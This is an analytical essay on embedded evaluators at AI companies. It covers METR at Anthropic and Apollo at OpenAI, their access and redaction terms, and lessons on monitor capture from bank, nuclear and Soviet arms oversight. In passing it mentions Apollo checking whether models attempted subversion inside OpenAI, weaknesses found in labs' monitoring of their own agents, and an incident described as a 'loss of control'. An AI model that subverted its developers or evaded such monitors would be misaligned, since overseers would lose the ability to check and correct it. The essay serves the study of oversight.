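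Apollo has published more about its own terms than OpenAI has about how the other groups may talk to its staff. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but evaluators can hardly judge why the company withheld a document they have not seen.

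### How close this comes to an employee's access

The table compares the two companies' terms. Where OpenAI's differ from group to group, it gives Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Outside groups at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about subversive behaviour |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, code, data and records, without Slack, the internal chat |
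| Conversations | Staff encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI, with others only after OpenAI is involved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or property grounds |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence behind them |

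"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because even employees of an AI company can't open everything. A fair test is whether evaluators can do what safety staff do without asking permission, such as searching internal systems, reading colleagues' discussions or stopping by someone's desk. METR's terms at Anthropic seem to meet this test, except for the gap in access to information about architecture. METR also has more freedom to publish than an employee, who normally could not publish criticism of the company.

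OpenAI's terms fail the test. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the four groups had access to Slack and only two seemed free to talk to employees. She values such conversations because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Transluce has said that its own assessment does not compare with employee-level access.

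OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord asks for very little, so the agreements probably satisfy it. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger promise.

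The narrow scope is defensible as research, because Apollo can learn more about a training run from reward records than from Slack, but it is a weakness for monitoring. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a partner in a joint programme would most want to know.

The approved list of interviewees matters for the same reason. Suppose one employee in 20 knows that a team skipped a required test. An evaluator who interviewed 15 employees picked at random would have about a 54 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knew (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If the company chose the 15, it could reduce that chance to zero, perhaps without meaning to, by approving only managers who know only the official version.

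In early December Apollo and OpenAI began arguing publicly about the terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says that outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from judging credibly whether OpenAI's systems pursue their developers' goals. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

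Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Chen, evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, to its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

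Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages and published a list of materials for the first, so Chen may be defending that list as a starting point, while Meinke fears OpenAI will provide nothing more. But evidence from a single training run can't settle one of the four claims, which concerns whether models have attempted subversion in daily use inside the company. If OpenAI adds no records of internal use before the four months end, Meinke's complaint will be justified.

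### Who controls the published report

The companies offered editorial freedom less readily in private than they had in public. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed, and a week later it announced that METR could publish without approval.

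Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not fairly describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right, however, to approve reports by firms new to its models. OpenAI said that it was seeking only its usual right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

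The companies mainly fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also had two security incidents in 2026, described in its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If evaluators work only on the host's computers, a break-in at their own offices should reveal less.

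Other precautions under discussion would have greater drawbacks. One is to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would quickly exhaust the small supply of experienced evaluators. Another is to have company employees observe the embedded team as it works, but employees would then have to raise anything awkward in front of a colleague. METR, by contrast, proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

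Apollo agreed, unusually, not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The two sides call OpenAI's confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If those records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and the request may reveal who talked. If OpenAI declines, the public learns only that OpenAI would not confirm something. There is a case for the rule, since employees repeat rumours and misremember dates, and a company ought to be able to correct mistakes before publication. But Apollo could also allow for this by giving OpenAI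 a right of reply and printing its denial alongside the engineer's account.

The terms have at least improved since the summer, when two evaluators completed a pilot at OpenAI but had no right to disclose that the company had redacted their summary. Apollo may now explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

### Money and other business

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to and free use of their models. It is funded by donations and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A company that dislikes a report therefore cannot cut METR's salaries, but it can decline to invite METR back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR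 and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report.

Few evaluators have donors on that scale. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in an interview with CNBC.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Accenture directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an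 embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, agrees that independence and transparency are critical, because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. In mid-October it added that its partnerships with organisations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

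The joint business presumably earns more when more clients use Claude, so a damning report on Claude could cost Accenture sales. Faculty's researchers may well be as honest as METR's, but readers could not tell whether a mild report reflected the evidence. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by giving Accenture tests that another laboratory can repeat, and by leaving judgements about Anthropic's own conduct to evaluators who sell it nothing.

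The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its staff now work closely with a company that wanted to buy it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated OpenAI's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

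OpenAI disputed this description and said it was still committed to embedding external assessors. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to the dismissed employees or to third parties. He also recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak called "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

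The two explanations could both be true. If the employees gave evaluators something that company policy required them to keep confidential, their contact with evaluators broke the policy. The public evidence does not show what they shared, whether a manager had approved it, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar disclosure to a supplier the same way. It therefore does not establish that the company punished them for helping an investigation.

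The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about information will probably tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI's approved list may even help, because the people on it at least know they may talk. A written list of subjects any employee may discuss with evaluators, and a promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it, would protect the others too. In their open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation.

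### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far of what this kind of access can produce. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote a second review after Anthropic sent it a revised version. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section of another report in which Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

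*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by METR and CNA, reports that outside researchers found weaknesses in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their own AI agents. The exercise at each company lasted three weeks. At OpenAI, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

METR's longest study, published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two of Anthropic's researchers met METR frequently and helped with the analysis. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive.

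Anthropic has set a threshold for stronger safeguards, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Luisa Rodriguez's podcast script *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR, which had read both the public and private versions of the report, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The published statement was true, but someone who saw only that sentence could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

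METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees' impressions alone would have been a poor guide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR found such answers hard to interpret. METR also changed its view of possible obstacles to further progress several times as it got more detailed information, which suggests that a visit of a few days would have produced a worse answer.

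Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR warned that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

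McCandlish's argument about the roadmap is serious, but the redactions have already left one dispute unresolved. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one model in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he found that progress had sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. Ord and other outsiders cannot check that evidence, so they have to take METR's word that it supports the higher figure.

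Earlier work needed fewer redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Evaluators should expect to publish less as they get closer to a company's most valuable knowledge. In a jointly run programme, the sending government could read the whole report, which would solve much of the problem unless that government or its companies were also competing with the host.

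McCandlish described the November study as separate from the embedded-evaluator scheme because the study had begun well before the scheme. It therefore does not test the narrower redactions that Anthropic promised METR on 15 October. Later that autumn, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed its own threshold and was evaluating the implications. METR's report may have contributed to this disclosure, as may securities law, which penalises companies for misleading investors.

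### The law behind the contracts

As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, whose access depends on contracts and promises. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he intends to let the companies continue policing themselves. A company that ended its evaluators' access would damage its reputation and might breach a contract.

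California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. It also protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not among these recipients, so the Act probably would not protect an employee who confided in one.

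The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models in many cases, with "appropriate" access for the evaluators. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code does not define appropriate access in practical terms, so a company could argue that Apollo's terms meet the standard, and an evaluator could dispute that.

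A court could impose stricter terms on one company. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the state wins or the two sides settle, OpenAI could have to accept an outside monitor, as ZTE did in Texas. The monitor could ask for the Slack messages that Apollo cannot see, and OpenAI would have to justify a refusal to a judge.

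## How monitors lose their independence

Even a monitor with a judge's backing works among the company's staff every day, and the judge hears only what the monitor decides to report. Over months or years, the monitor can become captured and start to favour the company in those decisions.

### Four routes to capture

Friendship is the most ordinary way for monitors to lose their independence. An evaluator who discovers that an engineer skipped a safety test may have eaten lunch with him every day for a year. She can easily persuade herself that speaking to him privately will fix the problem. It may well do so, but nobody outside the company will learn that the test was skipped.

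Monitors also rely on the host for information. A friendly manager can answer a question in five minutes that would take two weeks through formal channels, and he may be slower to help after a harsh report. A monitor who hopes to work for the host has an incentive to seem reasonable long before anyone makes an offer. Pride affects even monitors with no formal share in the work. An inspector who has followed a model since its first training run may feel she helped make it safe, and so see a late sign that it is unsafe as her own failure.

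A good monitor also becomes more lenient for proper reasons. A newcomer to a data centre might report every interrupted training run as suspicious. After three months she knows that chips often fail, and she stops reporting every interruption. This learning is a large part of what makes a resident monitor useful. If she later stops reading the logs of interrupted runs because the duty engineer has always been honest, capture has begun. The difference is whether she could still show an outsider her evidence for letting something pass.

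Both processes continue throughout a posting. The table uses invented figures to show how they might combine. The last column, the product of the other two, is the chance that the sending party hears of a breach.

| Year of posting | Chance of recognising a breach | Chance of reporting it once recognised | Chance that the sending party hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
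| 3 | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 4 | 65% | 70% | 46% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 35% |

This monitor is most useful in her third year. But each successor starts again at 30 per cent, so four-year postings would give the best average, about 44 per cent. Three or five years would be nearly as good, and one year much worse. Nobody knows the real figures, and they probably depend a good deal on the office the monitor reports to.

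### Deference at the New York Fed

Banks provide the fullest evidence, because American supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest ones and outsiders have reviewed the results several times. Infobae reported that Anthropic compared METR's team to these examiners when the team moved in, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks cannot dismiss their examiners, but SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

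The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervises some of the country's largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later told the Senate that in an earlier study for the New York Fed he had proposed that examiners start from each bank's strategy for making money and ask what risks it would bring.

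Beim's 27-page report described an institution where people avoided disagreement. Common Dreams (2014) reported that managers decided by consensus and that layers of vetting watered down examiners' findings. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted someone senior. Several people told Beim that supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and were less forceful as a result. In a footnote, he quoted a supervisor who said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reported that senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation but gave no argument for doing so, and that he refused.

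One supervisor's remark proves little about the whole institution, but three weeks is too short to form a deep friendship with a bank's managers. A newcomer who becomes deferential within a month has probably learned to defer from other examiners. If so, replacing people every few years would not help, because each new arrival would learn the same habits from those still there.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where the Fed had offices. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors disagreed. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months. According to CU Times (2014), she claimed this was because she was following the recommendations in Beim's report and the Fed was not.

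Segarra had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists published extracts in September 2014. In one recording, a senior colleague called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", yet the team raised only mild questions. The New York Fed strongly denied that it had failed to change its culture. A judge had dismissed Segarra's lawsuit that spring on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy.

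The recordings are good evidence of how one team talked, but not of why the Fed dismissed her, and journalists chose the extracts from many hours of tape. But *Senate Hearing 113-570* records that other former employees had also come forward with complaints about examination teams, including the one at JPMorgan. The Santander meeting is the more useful warning for a partner in an AI programme, because the examiners had recognised a problem and had the authority to press the bank about it, but hesitated because they didn't want to be rude.

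### Examiners with desks in the bank

In 2013, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked foreign supervisors to review its work. They came from Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose large banks had survived the crisis well, and a former International Monetary Fund official led them. The OCC (2013) published their findings that December.

The OCC already moved the head of each examination team every five years. The reviewers found that some examiners below that level had stayed with one bank for many years. These examiners could become stale and "too familiar with the mid-management", which led to perceptions of capture. The reviewers added that even an examiner with no loyalty to the bank may assume its controls are adequate if they have seen no others to compare them with.

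The reviewers advised the OCC to move most resident examiners into its own shared offices and keep a much smaller resident programme. Examiners based in a bank talked easily to its managers but less to fellow examiners at other banks. The reviewers also wanted every examiner to rotate between banks, with moves staggered so that a core team always knew the institution. They conceded that residents had better access to managers and information systems, and the bankers they met valued the frequent contact.

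The review team spent a little over a week on site, met managers from two large banks, and acknowledged that it could not analyse any area in depth. It reported "perceptions" of capture but did not claim to have found anyone treating a bank leniently.

In its reply, the OCC (2014) promised to rotate large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks. It also planned to expand a central group of experts from 21 people to 100, partly by taking examiners out of the banks. American Banker reported that about 130 of the 580 examiners in large-bank supervision then worked in shared OCC offices.

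The reviewers returned in 2016 and found both reforms half-finished (OCC, 2016). Most examiners who covered a single large bank still worked inside it. The share of staff in common offices had grown mainly because the new experts sat there. The rotation policy excluded staff in the union's bargaining unit. It also let examiners change jobs within one bank's team, for example from mortgages to trading, so they could keep the same friends in the building.

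Even so, the reviewers judged large-bank supervision more effective than it had been three years earlier. The OCC had kept examiners who knew each bank and given them colleagues who compared banks and could challenge the examiners' conclusions. That may be a better use of scarce experts than withdrawing examiners from the banks, though the reviewers still wanted them moved.

Their 2013 report also identified a reason for leniency that moving examiners elsewhere would not fix. OCC staff said that some examiners hesitated to downgrade a bank from the second-best rating to the third because the downgrade triggered automatic legal restrictions, which seemed too harsh in borderline cases. An AI agreement that halts all training after any adverse finding would put the same pressure on its monitors. They need a way to report minor problems without triggering such severe consequences.

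### Whether supervision still works

Economists have measured the effects of supervision more often than they have measured capture. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so both rate the same bank within a short time and the bank cannot choose between them. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared these ratings and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed the gap mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to a lesser extent, to thinner resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs.

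In 1983 the federal regulator of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that savings banks in that region then had fewer examinations and took more risk than similar ones elsewhere. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more supervisory attention, with banks of the same size that are not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, and did not grow more slowly or earn less.

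None of these studies isolates the effect of stationing examiners inside the bank, but they suggest that supervision reduces risk even when the supervisors are fallible and sometimes deferential. A partner that learns its monitors have grown too friendly should therefore try to repair the arrangement before it considers ending it.

### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had inspectors living near power stations since the late 1970s, and normally keeps at least two at each operating site. An inspector usually stays at one plant for no more than seven years. Federal regulations give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and require the operator to provide office space. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. METR has roughly similar access at Anthropic,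 but by contract rather than by law.

NRC staff may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and resident inspectors should limit their social contact with plant employees. That limit is awkward in a small town where the plant is the main employer and an inspector's children may share a classroom with the shift manager's. The NRC therefore also sends its managers to visit the sites and has specialists from regional offices carry out some of the inspections.

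The worst known failure of this system involved a lack of expertise as well as a lack of independence. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner liner. NRC inspectors had known of some signs, such as rusty deposits that kept clogging air filters, but did not realise what they meant. A later NRC review faulted staffing and training as well as the inspections.

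The clearest sign of deference came from NRC officials who worked away from the plant. In late 2001 they considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to save the owner money, which the NRC's leadership disputed. If the inspector general was right, rotating the resident inspectors would not have changed the decision, because the officials who made it did not live near the plant.

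Pressure can also come from above the regulator. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to seek more efficient ways to inspect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Some inspections surely cost more than they are worth, but cutting inspection hours would leave resident inspectors with the same friendships and less first-hand knowledge. An inspector who has seen a commissioner lose his job may also hesitate to report a finding that would shut a plant.

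### Soviet officers in the arms factories

The Soviet armed forces gave their monitors more power than either American regulator gives its residents. They stationed officers, called military representatives, inside arms factories to check the output. An officer could refuse substandard goods, and the factory then could not count them as delivered or collect payment. Mark Harrison and Andrei Markevich used Soviet archives to study this system under Stalin.

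The factory usually had no competitor, so the army could not take its order elsewhere. An officer who rejected a month's aircraft left his own service short, and officials in Moscow were likely to ask him why. The factory's managers also had good reason to win him over, since he could make them miss their production targets, and they controlled housing and other comforts that were scarce in most Soviet towns. Officers therefore ended up helping the factory meet its targets, sometimes by accepting work they should have refused.

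The representatives are one plausible reason that Soviet weapons were generally better made than Soviet consumer goods. But a right to reject protects a monitor's independence only if the sending party can do without what the monitor rejects. A government that has put all its money into one joint model, with no laboratory of its own, would be in the Soviet army's position. Its inspector could refuse to approve the model, but would know that nobody at home wanted a refusal. A monitor who can reject a model is also a more valuable target for capture than one who only writes reports.

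### What each remedy gives up

Rotation breaks up friendships between monitors and the people they oversee, but it also loses knowledge. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that examiners at the New York Fed, which Beim had criticised for deference to banks, had earlier seen a need to examine that office. They never did so, partly because a reorganisation had replaced much of the team and its knowledge was lost. This loss of knowledge is presumably why the OCC's foreign reviewers wanted moves to be staggered.

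Pairing inspectors makes a breach less likely to go unreported. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance of reporting a given breach, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will. The gain shrinks if they share an office and a social life, since they are likely to become more lenient together. Pairing also requires two experts for work that one could do.

Outside review has the best experimental support, from a trial on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally picked and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers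 changed several things together, so the results cannot be attributed to the repeat measurements alone. Repeating a smoke measurement is also easier than checking a judgement about whether a model is safe.

Limits on later employment are meant to keep monitors from going easy on an organisation they hope will hire them. The OCC's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington argued against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, then went to work for the bank in 2002. Senate investigators concluded that he had behaved more like the bank's advocate than its regulator. Congress responded with a law that bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave government.

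Riggs may be unusual. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of bank regulators and found that more of them left for private firms when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks hire people who understand the rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks widely reward leniency. A long ban on such moves would therefore deter many honest experts to stop a few people from trading leniency for jobs.

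### Keeping evaluators independent in AI

AI evaluators start closer to their hosts than bank examiners do. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that some of those employees also use. SE Gyges argues that the standards that apply to accountants might require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. According to Clubic, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because it and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement.

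*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar ties across the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve research organisations behind the evaluators' open letter. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

These links are stronger evidence of a shared outlook than of lenient judgement. People who joined the field because they fear AI may be harder on a company's safety claims than strangers would be, and still miss questions that nobody in their circle asks. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size of a staff survey, the wording of the questions and the reasoning based on the answers. A captured reviewer would probably not have written this criticism,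 but METR wrote it five months before its six people got desks at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of how they will judge the company after a year there.

The six can also hardly discuss their work with colleagues at METR. To protect its secrets, Anthropic has METR keep its other staff away from the work, even researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Most of the people with whom the six can discuss a doubt are therefore Anthropic employees. The OCC's reviewers had worried about a milder form of this isolation, in which examiners inside banks talked too little to their colleagues elsewhere.

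Rotation would be difficult. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas six people see "one slice of one company's output". If METR replaced two of the six every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and it would need four more qualified people each year from a very small pool. An evaluator who moved to a rival company would also take secrets with her, a problem the NRC has to a lesser degree. Two governments running a programme together could rotate people between the joint site and their own laboratories, where they would keep their skills up to date and work with colleagues who had nothing to gain from the host's approval.

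Monitors already work in pairs on some short visits. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to the three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, according to METR's list of reviews. A single METR employee did the similar test at Anthropic. Both tests found weaknesses, so they do not show how much a second person adds. A more useful pair might combine an AI specialist with someone from auditing or nuclear inspection, who would understand less of the code but would not want to work at an AI company.

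Outside review probably gives the most protection relative to the expertise it requires. Reviewers need not live on site or know the programme as well as the resident does. They could reopen a random fifth of the matters that the resident had closed and check the evidence for closing them. If she had wrongly dropped ten matters in a year, they would have about an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The resident would have to record every question she raised and why she let it go, which would also help her notice when she had stopped asking. The host would have to give a second small team clearance to read those records.

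Jobs are harder to police, since the host may be one of the few places where an evaluator could do the research she trained for. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independent evaluation misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting, and that the conditions are too lax about family and friends.

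Pending job offers are easy to deal with. Evaluators' contracts could bar them from working on any matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating for a job, as federal law already does for US officials. The agreement could also forbid the host to hire anyone from the monitoring team for a year after the posting ends. Evaluators could still join other companies, so this should deter fewer applicants than an industry-wide ban. The sending party could also enforce it fairly easily, because the field is so small that people notice who has moved where.

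Bak-Coleman also points out that the forum's conditions cannot address the hope of future access, which can sway even an evaluator who takes no money from the host. Clubic reports that Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually finance such work. The Gujarat trial supports that idea, but its researchers also assigned the auditors to factories. If a fund paid evaluators but the company still chose them, the hope of future access could still sway them.

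## What monitoring costs in trust and effectiveness

Paying evaluators from a fund, rotating them and checking their work make them more likely to report what they know, but may also reduce how much they learn. Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from colleagues who explain an odd log entry or mention that a friend has changed teams. Colleagues have less reason to share such things with someone who may pass them on to a foreign government.

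### Why a chief executive confides in a friendly board

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this conflict in company boards, which advise the chief executive and also monitor him for the shareholders. In the model, the chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that would earn shareholders the most, and he values getting his own way.

The shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then decides whether to tell the board what he knows about the company's prospects. The board decides how closely to monitor him, and closer monitoring makes it more likely to take control from him. It also gives him advice, which is better if he has shared his information. Finally, whoever has control chooses the project.

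A board that knows the facts monitors more closely, because it can choose well if it takes control. The chief executive expects this. If the board is fairly friendly, he shares what he knows, because the better advice is worth the extra risk of losing control. If the board is very independent, he keeps quiet, and it has to monitor him while knowing little about the company. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board, but not one so friendly that it would never overrule him, whatever it learned.

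A government choosing an embedded person is in much the same position as the shareholders. If it sends someone who acts like a prosecutor, the host's engineers will probably say little, and if it sends an old friend of the laboratory's director, it may never get a critical report. The model simplifies disclosure to a single choice by the chief executive, whereas engineers decide many times a day whether to mention something.

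### A colleague's calculation

Suppose a colleague shares a fact only if the help he gets in return, b, is greater than the chance that the embedded person reports it, m, times the harm that a report would do him, h. He shares it if

b > mh.

Suppose he could share 100 facts, with b spread evenly between 0 and 10 and h equal to 20 for all of them. If the embedded person reports one fact in ten, mh is 2, so he shares the 80 facts for which the help is worth more than 2. The table shows what happens as she reports a larger share.

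| Chance of reporting a fact (m) | Help needed before he shares (mh) | Facts she hears | Facts she reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 50 | 12 or 13 |
| 40% | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, an embedded person hears less as the share she reports increases. Her government learns more at first, then less, so someone who reports 40 per cent of what she hears tells it no more than someone who reports 10 per cent, and understands the programme much less well.

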